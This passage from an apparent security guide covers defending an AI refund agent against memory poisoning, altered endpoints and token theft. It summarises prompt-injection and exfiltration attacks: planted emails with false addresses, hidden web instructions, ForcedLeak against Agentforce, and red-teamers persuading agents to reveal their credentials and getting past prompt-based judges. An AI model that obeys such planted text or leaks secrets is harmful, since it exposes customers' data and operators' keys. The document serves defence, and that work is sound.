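Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap with their GhostWriter emails. A version of PromptArmor running on GPT-5.4-mini detected 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely stated a false fact. DataFilter detected none of either kind.

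Better detectors would probably raise these numbers, but their ability to catch a false address is limited, because a genuine notice that the processor has moved and a false one can be identical except for the server's name. The retailer can tell them apart by checking who sent the email and asking the processor to confirm the change.

### Source labels that survive summarising

The harness could label each note with the source of its content. It can track which tool delivered each piece of text, so it can record "email, outside sender, 3 March" without relying on the model. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the origin when the agent saves a note, and letting the agent demote or quarantine notes from untrusted sources when it retrieves them.

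Summarising is where a label most easily gets lost. The model takes in twenty texts from different places and writes one paragraph, and a label inside one of the texts may not make it into the paragraph. Two designs avoid this. In one, the harness summarises each source separately, so that every summary has a single origin. Dash and colleagues' proposal for compaction filters, which would distinguish trusted from untrusted content, points the same way. In the other, the label is a separate field that the model can't edit, and a summary takes the label of its least trusted ingredient:

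label(summary) = the lowest label among the texts that went into it

Under this rule, a summary of nineteen engineers' notes and one outside email counts as outside material. So does the agent's own record of a refund it issued while the false note was in its context, which matters because planted text tends to spread through later records. The drawback is that labels only go down, so an agent that reads outside email all day will soon have a memory made up almost entirely of untrusted entries, and a user who wants to rely on one has to confirm it.

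A label also has to limit what the agent can do with an entry. Zang and colleagues' attack still succeeded in more than half of cases when the agent only gave labelled memories less weight. The refund agent's harness could enforce a stricter rule in ordinary code by blocking any request that carries a token if its address came from an entry labelled as coming from outside. The model could still read the note and tell an engineer that the processor seems to have moved.

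### AM-Sentry and its scoring

Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, the most thoroughly tested defence of this kind. A language model scores each candidate entry before the agent saves it, and ordinary code applies thresholds to the scores. AM-Sentry has three policies of increasing strictness and an optional screen that checks entries again when the agent retrieves them.

The loosest policy only has the model decide whether the entry will be useful, and it let most attacks through. The middle one uses the source. It admits an entry if both of these hold:

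0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust > 0.4

type × (1 − origin) < 0.6

Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. Origin is high for trusted sources, and type is high for entries that tell the agent what to do. The second formula measures danger, and working it through for the published scores shows what the policy can stop:

| Type of entry | The user (1.0) | Internal email (0.8) | Client's email (0.5) | Untrusted email (0.2) | Unknown (0.0) |
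|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (1.0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.80** | **1.00** |
| Workflow (0.7) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | **0.70** |
| Contact information (0.1) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Only the three bold values fail. A changed address counts as contact information or a plain fact, which scores zero, so it passes from any source. It can still fail the usefulness test, but an entry the model considers essential scores 0.6 there even with no trust. This may partly explain why the middle policy still admitted roughly 70% or more of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

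The strictest policy did much better. A model checks each entry against a seven-point list and rejects it outright if it judges that the entry could do harm, for instance by redirecting communications. A second model then looks for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first. With three of the four models, the agents saved an average of 15% of planted entries, compared with about 98% when they had no defence. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, applied the checklist poorly and saved 77%. With the retrieval screen added, attacks succeeded from start to finish in under 12% of cases on average, or 20% with Llama.

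The source makes up only 30% of the final score, so an entry with a source score of zero can still reach 0.7, well above the pass mark of 0.4. Most of the protection comes from the model recognising dangerous content. It does this better than the detectors because its instructions describe the danger, while the detectors look for hidden commands.

Torres and colleagues measured how much the defence reduced the agent's usefulness in a simulated working week that included changed deadlines and contact details. For A-Mem, the memory design they report in most detail, the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones dropped by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the agent chose the right tool about as often as before. Usefulness fell more with Llama, because it also blocked legitimate entries. These losses are small. However, the attackers in the tests didn't know about the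 defence, and somebody who had read the paper could word an email to satisfy the checklist. The researchers also chose the weights in their formulas by intuition.

### Trust scores and signed memories

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) tested a defence that did not check where a memory entry came from. Their agent answered questions about patients' health records, and the attacks tried to convince it that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number, much like a false notice that a processor has moved. The defence gave each candidate entry a trust score based on the safety of its code, its relevance to the question, whether the answer was correct and whether it contained known attack phrases. The model that ran the agent also acted as its guard.

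With GPT-4o-mini, the system considered 23 entries and rejected all of them, including the harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them malicious, and gave every accepted entry a perfect score. A second filter at retrieval would have let them all through, since it relied on the same scores. Sunil and colleagues describe the result as a "confidence filter" rather than a security filter. They suggest comparing any claimed redirect with a database that the attacker can't alter. For the refund agent, that means the retailer's signed record of the processor's address.

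The same experiments suggest that correct entries already in memory offer some protection. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when the memory began empty and 6.67% when it already held six correct entries, two of them about the patient in question. The rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten entries at a time instead of three. The tests used one pair of patients, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

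Signatures can protect memory as well as files. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, got a data-analysis agent to load false records of past successes from a project's documentation. Only 10 of the 110 records were false, but they made up 23 of the 48 the agent retrieved for twelve ordinary questions. Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record after a task succeeds, with a key in protected hardware, and discard any record without a valid signature. They haven't tested this or measured its drawbacks, which would include losing every useful note the agent saved before it had a key.

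Signing entries would stop an attacker who writes straight into the memory database, as Patlan and colleagues did with an agent that moved cryptocurrency. It would do much less against the false email, because the refund agent reads the email, saves the new address itself and signs the entry. The signature then shows that the agent wrote the entry, but the retailer needs to know who gave the agent the address.

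### Prompts that users approve without reading

All of these checks eventually depend on a person's approval, and people get used to saying yes. Cursor's new rule may make this worse, since developers who are prompted over an added space learn that most prompts are unimportant. Backslash Security says most people accept the trust prompt for a project they have just copied. Neither Backslash nor Check Point measured how often users approve a changed entry, so it is hard to say how much protection a new prompt adds.

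The harness can solve part of the problem by reading the entry, discarding spacing and comments, and hashing only the address, the command and its inputs. It would then prompt the user only when one of those changed, which might be once a year for a base URL. The prompt should show the old and new addresses and who made the change.

Some decisions should not go to the user. An administrator who can look up whether a gateway belongs to the company is a better judge of that than a developer who wants to get on with a task. Unattended agents have no user to ask, so they need another way to make these decisions.

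### Insiders and stolen accounts

A check on authorship will not catch a colleague with permission to change the settings, or a thief using that colleague's login. This was the expected attacker in the Cursor case. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the attacker needed write access to a branch of the project that the victim was using, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. The history of the altered entry would have listed a real team member as the author.

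AM-Sentry has the same gap. Under its middle policy, an explicit instruction from an internal email address scores 0.20 for danger, far below the limit of 0.6. Yet Torres and colleagues warn about attackers inside the organisation, including contractors and vendors, because these insiders know the names and projects that make a false message convincing.

If a change needs a second approver, an attacker needs two accounts. This helps a good deal against stolen accounts but somewhat less against an insider, whose colleagues may approve a routine-looking change out of trust. Approval is safer if the approver confirms the address with a source that the person who made the change doesn't control, for example by calling the processor on a number from the original contract. This takes little effort for an address that changes once a year.

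Even when an insider's change passes the check, the retailer can use the recorded date of the change to find the affected refunds in its log.

### A correct setting that names a dishonest relay

Suppose a retailer buys its model access through a router, a service that passes requests on to several AI providers. An engineer enters the router's address, a colleague approves it for exactly this data, and nobody alters it afterwards. Checking where the setting came from would reveal no problem. But if the router's operator copies the conversations or sells the keys, the retailer loses the same data it would have lost if someone had changed the address.

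These aren't redirected requests by the definition used here, since the retailer chose the stored address. Provenance checks examine the address and its history, so they can't detect dishonest handling of the requests sent there. Users of the "heibai" package may have been in this position if its operator was an unofficial reseller.

A router has to decrypt each request to pass it on, so it can read everything. It can also alter the model's reply, which contains the tool calls that the harness will run. A malicious router could change an amount or a payee in one of these calls before the harness receives it. Signed settings don't prevent this, because the harness would be following its instructions correctly. If AI providers signed their replies, the harness could detect such changes, though the router could still read the traffic.

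Routers that aren't malicious carry some of the same risk. Because of a flaw, LiteLLM sent its operators' OpenAI keys to servers that callers had chosen. When a relay holds many keys, a single flaw can expose many of them.

The retailer can test a router by sending it a fake customer record with a working email address, or a key that has no permissions and raises an alarm when anyone uses it. If the retailer has sent the record or key nowhere else and somebody writes to the address or tries the key, the router or someone with access to it is probably responsible. If nobody does, the router may still be leaking data, because its operator could copy the data and wait, or steal only from accounts that look valuable. Buying directly from the model's provider leaves the retailer with one fewer party to trust, but it loses the convenience of the router.

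## Limiting agents to approved addresses

An endpoint allowlist is a list of the only addresses an agent's requests may reach. If an attacker gets a false address past the checks on a setting's origin, the harness will try to send the next refund there, but the allowlist can still block the request. It applies to every address the harness tries to use, including one with a valid signature.

### How a list stops a refund

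The refund agent's list of approved addresses might have three entries: the payment processor, the AI provider and the retailer's order database. Suppose an attacker has changed the processor's base URL before the agent handles the kettle refund.

1. A firewall blocks every outgoing connection from the agent's machine except those that go through a proxy that the retailer runs on another machine.
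2. The harness reads the altered base URL and asks the proxy for a connection to that server.
3. The proxy compares the server's name with the list and finds no match.
4. The proxy refuses the connection, logs the name and alerts an engineer.

The refund is delayed, but the attacker's server receives neither the token nor the order details. The alert is nearly as useful as the refusal, because a refund relayed through the attacker's server would cause no errors to reveal the altered setting.

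The firewall has to block everything by default and then allow exceptions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many machines), first denies all traffic in both directions, then permits name lookups, connections to the gateway for the agent's tools, and connections to a short list of outside hosts, typically just the AI provider. The rules identify these hosts by name because the numeric addresses of outside services change.

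An approved name can still lead to an unexpected address. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents. Its proxy refuses even an approved name if it leads to an address inside the private network.

The retailer has to write the list of approved addresses separately from the settings. If the harness built the list from the addresses in its settings files, an attacker who changed the base URL would also change the list.

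### A list in the prompt, the harness or the network

The easiest place to put a list of approved addresses is the prompt, with an instruction to send refund data only to those addresses. This doesn't protect the ordinary refund tool, because the model never handles the address. It might help if the address comes from a memory note, but the model could still follow the note instead of the instruction.

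*NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks by planting hostile text in the material they read. The researchers ran each defence 240 times across three models. Without a defence, the agents ended with an unsafe action in 82.50% of runs. Safety rules in the prompt cut this to 25.63%, and the best prompt technique cut it to 18.33%. Adding a second model to screen the text cut it to 10.00%. With a gate in ordinary code that required trusted proof of authorisation, the researchers observed no unsafe actions. That result assumes attackers can't tamper with the records the gate checks. The tasks also involved changes to networks rather than stolen data, so the ranking of the defences probably carries over to data theft better than the percentages do.

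A list in the harness is ordinary code, so persuading the model doesn't change it. The harness can also apply detailed rules based on the tool's name, the account and each field of the request. But it can check only the requests that its own code sends. A program that the agent starts, or a malicious package on the same machine, may open its own connections.

A list on the network covers all of those programs, but a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can check little beyond the server's name. The retailer should therefore keep a short list of approved hosts on the network and put the detailed rules in the harness.

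The agent must not be able to edit the list of approved addresses, wherever it is stored. Otherwise one injected instruction could make the agent add an address, and every later request to that address would pass. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes keeping the rules on a separate machine that the agent has no login for. The list of permitted web addresses is empty by default, and the system refuses any tool that the rules don't mention.

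### The full matching rule

A host name alone is a crude test, because one server can hold many customers' accounts and offer many functions. A stricter list has entries with four parts: a host, an account, a purpose and the permitted kinds of data. For a request *r* and a list *L*, the rule is:

allow *r* only if some entry *e* in *L* has
host(*r*) = host(*e*), account(*r*) = account(*e*), purpose(*r*) = purpose(*e*) and data(*r*) ⊆ data(*e*)

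The last condition requires the entry to permit every kind of data in the request. A single entry must meet all four conditions. Otherwise, the harness could combine the processor's host with the AI provider's permission to receive conversations, and send a customer's whole conversation to the processor.

The processor's entry would cover the retailer's merchant account, the issuing of refunds, and the order number, name, amount, processor's token and any bank details needed for a transfer. The AI provider's entry would cover the retailer's own account, running the model, and the conversation, order details and model key. Here are five requests that the refund agent might make:

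| Request | Host-only list | Full rule |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp refund, sent to the processor | Allows | Allows |
| The kettle refund, sent to an attacker's server after a change to the base URL | Refuses | Refuses: unknown host |
| A prompt about the kettle, sent to the real AI provider through a stranger's account | Allows | Refuses: wrong account |
| The whole customer list, uploaded to the AI provider's file storage | Allows | Refuses: wrong purpose and wrong data |
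| A refund by bank transfer, sent to the processor with a payee taken from a planted memory | Allows | Allows |

The stranger's account has a real counterpart in the npm installer that put its author's API keys into users' agent settings.

Both lists allow the transfer to the false payee because the rule does not check a recipient named inside the request. The retailer would need to add a condition, such as paying refunds only to the account that made the original payment. *aiAuthZ* has rules for recipients as well as web addresses, which is the right approach for emails and transfers.

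SplitBench enforces the account and purpose conditions with a separate relay for model requests. The relay adds the credentials itself and by default forwards only requests to run the model. This blocks access to the provider's file storage, where one test run could otherwise leave material for another. OpenAI (2026) checks the account by tying its employees' use of Codex to the company's own workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, customers using the cloud version of Codex can limit HTTP methods as well as domains, for example to allow reading but not sending. Limiting the methods is a rough check on purpose.

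A few lines of code can check the kind of data in a refund, because the tool has three known fields to compare with the entry. Conversations are much harder to check because they are free text.

### What NVIDIA's red team found

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Those that the testers could exploit typically had weak control over who could use them, tools that ran arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing connections, and secrets in plain text.

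With no limits on outgoing connections, an attacker can take data out and also work directly on the agent's machine. Under strict limits, the testers had to do everything through the agent. They had to keep it cooperative, get results past its output filters and restart the session when it began to refuse. This made their attacks slower and less reliable.

Limiting agents to approved addresses didn't stop the leaks altogether. Several agents could read their own credentials, and the testers persuaded them to reveal those credentials in the chat. The refund agent has the same weakness, because its replies to customers also leave the company and a list of approved addresses doesn't control what those replies contain.

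The protection NVIDIA's testers met most often was an instruction in the system prompt, sometimes with a second model as judge. NVIDIA describes three techniques that reliably defeated such protections, which fits the *NetInjectBench* results. It recommends blocking outgoing connections by default, allowing only the endpoints the agent's tasks need, and enforcing this at every network boundary with controls the agent can't reach. These findings come from the testers' experience, not a controlled comparison, but the testers attacked agents built for actual use, which most of the academic experiments did not.

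### The limits that coding agents document

Claude Code and Codex both come with network limits. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Sandbox off; once it is on, the list starts empty and a new host triggers a prompt | No network access for commands |
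| Requests the list covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands and the programs they start |
| Requests with separate rules | Web fetching, local MCP servers, hooks | Web search, which uses a stored index by default |
| Protection of settings | Sandboxed commands can't write to Claude Code's settings files or MCP list | The project's .codex folder is read-only |
| Company control | Administrators can make their list the only one that counts | Administrators can set requirements that users can't override |

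A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and servers. Claude Code's sandboxed commands have no direct route to the network, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks each host name, much like the retailer's proxy. Anthropic protects the settings files because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions. As a result, a sandboxed command that fetches a colleague's changes can fail if they include a new settings file.

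By this description, the list would not have stopped the redirections that Backslash Security observed, because it covers the shell commands that Claude Code runs and not Claude Code's own requests to the AI provider, which carry the sign-in token. Anthropic's solution for everything outside the sandbox is to run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox software, with its own list of hosts. A developer who has switched on the built-in sandbox could easily assume that it already covers the whole program.

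Several defaults also favour convenience. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, it runs commands without one unless a setting forbids it. A user who answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a prompt about a new host approves that host for later sessions too. In Codex, network access and the list of approved addresses are separate settings, so enabling only network access gives commands an unrestricted connection.

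Both products can also let a model decide whether to allow new hosts. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude names the hosts that a command needs and a classifier model reviews them. Codex can send blocked network requests to a reviewer agent. OpenAI uses this reviewer for its own staff, alongside a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Model review saves people from constant prompts, but it again relies on the kind of judge that NVIDIA's testers fooled. A company can avoid this problem in Claude Code by locking the list, which makes the proxy refuse every unlisted host without asking anyone. That seems better for an unattended agent like the retailer's, which seldom needs a new host.

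### Experiments on data theft

The closest experiment is in *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent sensitive data and asked it to summarise a web page with hidden instructions to send the data to their server. The agent sent the data in about 89% of 480 runs, and 95% of the successful attacks got past checks that looked only at its final answer. Domain allowlists and checks on redirects (pages that forward a visitor to another address) were considerably more effective than defences in the prompt, which gave limited protection.

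The agent ran on a small model (Qwen 2.5, seven billion parameters) with almost no standing instructions, so the figure for a well-built product is probably lower than 89%. The experiment also tested a false task, not a redirected request.

No published experiment seems to have altered an agent's stored endpoint and measured how much data leaves with and without a list of approved addresses. A simple version would tell us little, since a working proxy always refuses an unlisted server. It would be more useful to measure how often companies' real lists contain a host that an attacker could use, but nobody appears to have done that either.

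Lists of approved addresses also do little against attacks that stay inside approved systems. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) makes this point about attacks on an application's own database and on users' browsers. In the Salesforce Einstein demonstration, the agent also changed customer records without connecting to an outside server.

### An approved domain may change hands

A list entry contains a name, and the retailer trusts the name because of the company behind it. The name can outlast that relationship.

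In 2025, Noma Security demonstrated an attack called ForcedLeak on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, the attacker hides instructions in a web form for potential customers, and the form's contents go into the company's customer database. When an employee asks Agentforce to process the entry, the agent collects email addresses and sends them in a request to an outside server.

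Salesforce's list of trusted domains should have made that request hard to send. But Salesforce had let one of the domains expire, so anybody could have registered it and received the data. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's explanation that the expired domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control".

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking its agents from sending output to any address not on a list of trusted URLs. This is an improvement, but it relies on the same assumption for every domain a customer adds. The retailer can reduce the risk by checking who owns each domain and setting each entry to expire before the domain's registration does. It should also delete entries as soon as it stops using a service. With three entries, this takes a few minutes a year.

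### An approved host may serve other accounts

Many trustworthy companies run sites that host material from anyone who signs up. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators how to approve outside data sources, using the address of Google Docs as its example. Approving that address covers every document there, including those of people outside the administrator's company. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak out. It also notes that its proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, and recommends one that does for companies that need a stronger guarantee.

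In its advice about Claude Code, Backslash likewise says that limiting outside hosts stops crude theft but does nothing if the base URL points to a host already on the approved list.

The full rule handles this if the harness can identify the account. The retailer can also choose services that give each customer a separate host name, so that a list of approved hosts also limits which accounts the agent can reach. If neither is possible, the retailer should leave shared hosts off the list of any agent that handles customer records.

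### A list may grow too long to maintain

When Salesforce began enforcing its trusted URL lists on 8 September 2025, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents used or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Administrators in that position have good reason to add any domain their agents might need and little reason to remove one later.

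A rough calculation shows why length matters. Suppose each entry has a 0.5% chance per year of becoming unsafe, through an expired domain or in some other way, and that the entries are independent. For a list of *n* entries, the chance that at least one becomes unsafe within a year is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

For the refund agent's three entries this is about 1.5%, and for 200 entries it is about 63%. The 0.5% is invented, but for any similar figure the risk grows quickly with the number of entries. A wildcard, which approves all the names under a domain, shortens the list without removing the risk, because each of those names is still a possible destination. OpenAI's documentation advises narrower rules than a wildcard for all public hosts.

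### Agents that must browse

An approved list of three hosts suits a refund agent because it rarely needs to contact a new one. Such a list is harder to write for an agent that compares prices or researches suppliers, because its operator can't know in advance which sites it will need.

The best measurement of how restrictions affect agents' performance and cost comes from coding agents. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve agents on 89 tasks under three levels of restriction. The strictest level combined a fixed list of domains with a mostly read-only file system and a full lockdown of privileges. Under it, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven of the tasks had no solution that obeyed the rules.

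The network list may account for only a small part of the drop in success rates. The middle level removed administrator rights but left the network open. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% at that level, and only slightly further, to 53.9%, at the strictest level. Grok 4.5 lost 9.0 points at the middle level and 7.1 at the strictest. Each agent tried each task only three times, and the strictest level changed several things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the list.

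The researchers also didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so each one appeared to an agent as an unexplained failure. Most of the additional task failures came from agents running out of time or finishing with a wrong answer. Listing the approved addresses in the prompt, while enforcing the list elsewhere, might prevent some of these failures.

For general browsing the loss would be much larger, because the agent could not reach most of the web. Codex reduces the problem with its stored index of web pages, which lets an agent search without contacting the sites. But an index may lack today's prices, and its pages can still contain hostile text.

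The retailer could also split the work between two agents. One would have open access to the web but no customer records or tokens, while the refund agent would have that data and the short list of approved addresses. *Sandlock* (2026) proposes a stricter split within a single task, in which the stage that reads untrusted content has no network connection and the stage with the connection never receives that content. This suits jobs whose downloads are known in advance, but it suits research less well, because an agent has to read one page to decide which page to open next.

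With two agents, the retailer has to control what passes between them. If the refund agent asks whether a lamp model has been recalled, the browsing agent needs a product number but no customer data, so the harness can allow only a product number in the question. The answer may contain a false refund address that the browsing agent picked up from a hostile page, and the refund agent may save it. The list of approved addresses would still stop the refund agent from sending anything there, but it wouldn't catch a false statement about the recall.

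This reply seems convincing for the refund agent, since very little of its work needs both customer data and the open web. It is weaker for a personal assistant that books travel with whichever airline is cheapest, because the assistant has to send a passport number to a site that nobody had listed beforehand. A person then has to approve the particular airline and the particular data, which gives little protection if they don't check the request carefully.

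## Making tokens and card data useless to the wrong recipient

If an attacker changes the refund agent's base URL and the list of approved addresses doesn't stop the request, the kettle refund goes to the attacker's server. How much the attacker gains depends on what the retailer and its payment processor decided beforehand about the token, the card data and the number of fields in the request.

### Why a bearer token works for whoever receives it

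Many online services issue tokens through a standard called OAuth. The client, here the agent's harness, requests a token from an authorisation server and sends it to a resource server, such as the payment processor's, which carries out the requested operation. If the token is a bearer token, the processor checks whether it is genuine, unexpired and valid for the operation, but cannot check who sent it, so it cannot tell the retailer from an attacker who has copied the token.

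*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes this attack almost exactly. An attacker sets up a fake resource server and gets a client to send it a token that is valid at the real one. The attack assumes that the client gets the server's address at run time from a user's or administrator's configuration, as it does with a stored endpoint, instead of having it fixed in its code. The document recommends limiting each token to one recipient and tying it to the client that requested it.

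### Tokens limited to one recipient

The standard method is in Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig's *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*. For the refund agent it works like this:

1. The harness asks the authorisation server for a token and includes a "resource" parameter, normally the address of the server where it will use the token.
2. The authorisation server decides whether to accept that address. If not, it returns an error and issues no token.
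3. Otherwise it issues a token marked with its intended recipient, called the audience.
4. The processor compares the audience with its own identity and rejects any token meant for another server.

Whether a captured token works at the real processor depends on where the harness gets the address in step 1. If it uses the same altered base URL as the refund, it requests a token for the attacker's server. A strict authorisation server rejects the request, so the harness has no token to send. A less strict one issues a token that the real processor will reject, so the attacker can't use it to relay the refund. The refund then fails, which leaves an error for somebody to investigate.

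If an engineer hardcodes the processor's name as the token's audience but leaves the base URL in a settings file, an attacker who changes the URL can make the harness request a token that is valid at the real processor and send it to them. The attacker can then use it. Hardcoding the audience removes the protection, even though it looks safer, unless the harness also checks that the audience matches the address it is about to use. For this reason, the IETF says the audience has to be the actual address to which the client will send requests.

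Restricting a token to one audience limits the damage to one service, even if the audience is badly chosen. A thief who captures a token meant only for the processor can't use it to copy the retailer's two million customer records. Campbell and colleagues discourage tokens with several recipients, because any recipient can use the token at the others. They also advise including the customer-specific part of the address in the audience when many customers share a host, so that a token for one account doesn't work in another.

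### Tokens tied to a key

Another approach makes the token useless without a private key that never leaves the client. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe a version that works inside ordinary web requests.

1. The harness creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it attaches a short statement, called a proof, signed with the private key.
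2. The authorisation server issues a token tied to the public key.
3. For every later request, the harness signs a new proof that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The processor checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token and that the proof is recent and matches the request. If any check fails, it refuses.

The attacker at the false address receives the token and one proof. That proof contains the attacker's address, so the real processor rejects it, and the attacker can't sign another. The attacker therefore can't use the token at the real address or successfully relay the refund.

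This also depends on the harness building the proof from the address it actually sends to. If it took the proof's address from a separate, unaltered setting, the attacker would receive a valid proof for the real processor and could use it for one request before it became too old. That request could contain a different amount, because the proof doesn't cover the request's body. The loss would still be much smaller than from a token the attacker could use repeatedly.

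*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, puts the check in the encrypted connection. Normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorisation server ties the token to the client's certificate, for example by putting a hash of the certificate in the token. The processor must check that the certificate used on the connection matches the one tied to the token, and reject the request if it doesn't. An attacker at the false address sees the token and the certificate but doesn't get the private key, so they can't use the token on their own connection to the processor.

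| Token captured at the false address | Does it work at the real processor? | Can the attacker relay the refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token with no set recipient | Yes | Yes |
| Limited to the address the harness is using | No | No |
| Limited to a recipient fixed in the code | Yes, but not at other services | Yes |
| Tied to a key (DPoP) | No | No, if the proof contains the address in use |
| Tied to a certificate | No | No |

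The experts who write these standards don't quite agree on whether recipient limits or key-binding is easier. Fett and colleagues say that limiting recipients has proved too cumbersome for many deployments and call key-binding more robust. The IETF notes that recipient limits need no cryptography on the client's side, although the client needs a separate token for each server. The refund agent uses only three services, so separate tokens would be little trouble. If the retailer could have only one protection, key-binding seems the better choice, because a wrongly configured address would expose at most a request or so instead of a reusable token. Some banks already use key-binding. FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking and similar services, requires it and accepts either method of key-binding.

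Key-binding has drawbacks. A malicious package on the agent's machine can sign proofs with the private key, or steal the key if it is stored in an ordinary file. Mutual TLS conflicts with a company proxy that decrypts traffic to inspect it, because the proxy ends the harness's connection and opens its own, so it would need the key.

All of these methods also assume that the harness reaches the genuine authorisation server, whose address is itself stored in the settings. If an attacker changes that address, the harness may send the attacker a client secret, which is effectively a password for requesting tokens. The attacker could then request new tokens tied to their own key. A client that identifies itself with a certificate sends no such secret.

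### What the MCP specification requires

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification makes authorisation optional. When a remote server uses it, clients must include the resource parameter, which identifies the server by its address, in their requests for permission and for the token. Model Context Protocol (2025) already had this rule in June of that year. Servers must accept only tokens issued for them and must not pass a client's token on to another service.

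Suppose an attacker changes an MCP server's address in an agent's settings:

1. The client contacts the attacker's server without a token.
2. The attacker's server refuses and tells the client which authorisation server to use. It can point to the genuine one.
3. The user signs in on the genuine login page.
4. The client asks for a token and gives the attacker's address as the recipient.

An authorisation server that supports the parameter refuses the request or issues a token that the genuine MCP server will reject. A server that ignores the parameter may issue its usual token, and the client then sends the attacker a working credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the binding works only if the authorisation server supports it. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says developers still widely omit both the parameter and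 the server's check. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because support is optional.

*OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorisation server tell the client which recipient a new token is valid for. A client could then notice that the server had ignored the recipient it requested, and withhold the token. The proposal is an individual draft from March 2026, not a standard. The IETF's best-practice document advises against a similar idea because research found that many clients skip such checks or get them wrong. The draft would still help a retailer that writes its own harness and can make sure the check runs.

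The specification requires clients to send tokens as bearer tokens and doesn't require them to be bound to a key, so whoever captures a token with the right audience can use it. Its authorisation rules also leave out MCP servers that run on the user's own machine, which are supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, by the network security vendor Tigera, adds that the July changes don't cover authorisation of individual requests. Under these rules alone, a token that allows a $50 refund may also allow one of $5,000.

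### Keeping the secret in a credential broker

Binding a token requires support from the service that issues and accepts it. The API keys that Claude Code sends are plain secrets with no recipient attached, and a customer can't add one. A credential broker helps with keys like these. This separate program holds the secret and adds it to a request only after checking where the request is going.

1. The harness prepares the refund without a token and passes it to the broker.
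2. The broker compares the destination with a list that the agent can't edit.
3. If the destination is the processor, the broker adds the processor's token and sends the request over its own connection.
4. If not, it refuses and raises an alert.

The broker that checks the address also has to send the token. If it handed the token to the harness after approving an address, the harness could still read a different address from its settings and send the token there. SplitBench's relay for model requests already adds credentials this way.

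If an altered setting makes the harness bypass the broker, the attacker receives the order details but no token. The retailer can also block that route by allowing the agent's machine to connect only to the broker.

Another reason to keep secrets out of the agent's environment, according to NVIDIA's red team, is that an agent that can run commands can print its environment variables. Conventional advice is to store secrets in those variables so that they never reach the disk, which is reasonable when only the company's own code runs there. The testers also found tokens in command histories, code repositories and the files where command-line tools store logins. NVIDIA recommends a dedicated secrets manager that supplies each secret only to the process that needs it. This is hard to reconcile with MCP's rule for local servers, which puts their credentials in the environment, so the retailer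 should at least start those servers in an environment that the agent's commands can't read.

A broker doesn't prevent misuse of the real service. If a hostile email persuades the agent to refund a stranger, the request still goes to the processor's correct address, so the broker adds the token. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds every key, and its list of destinations needs the same protection as any other stored endpoint. LiteLLM's flaw is an example of a program that held the keys but didn't check the destination.

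### Short lifetimes and narrow permissions

Where a service accepts only bearer tokens, the retailer can still limit how long a stolen one works. Suppose the attacker captures a token just after it is issued, and the retailer corrects the false address but doesn't know to cancel the token. The agent gets a new token whenever the old one expires. The table uses the earlier example of a token that lets the attacker copy 100 records a second from a database of two million.

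| Token lifetime | Exposure after one captured request | Records copied | Exposure if the address stays false for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 2,000,000 (all) | Up to 97 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 2,000,000 (all) | Up to 8 days |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 360,000 | Up to 7 days and 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 30,000 | Up to 7 days and 5 minutes |

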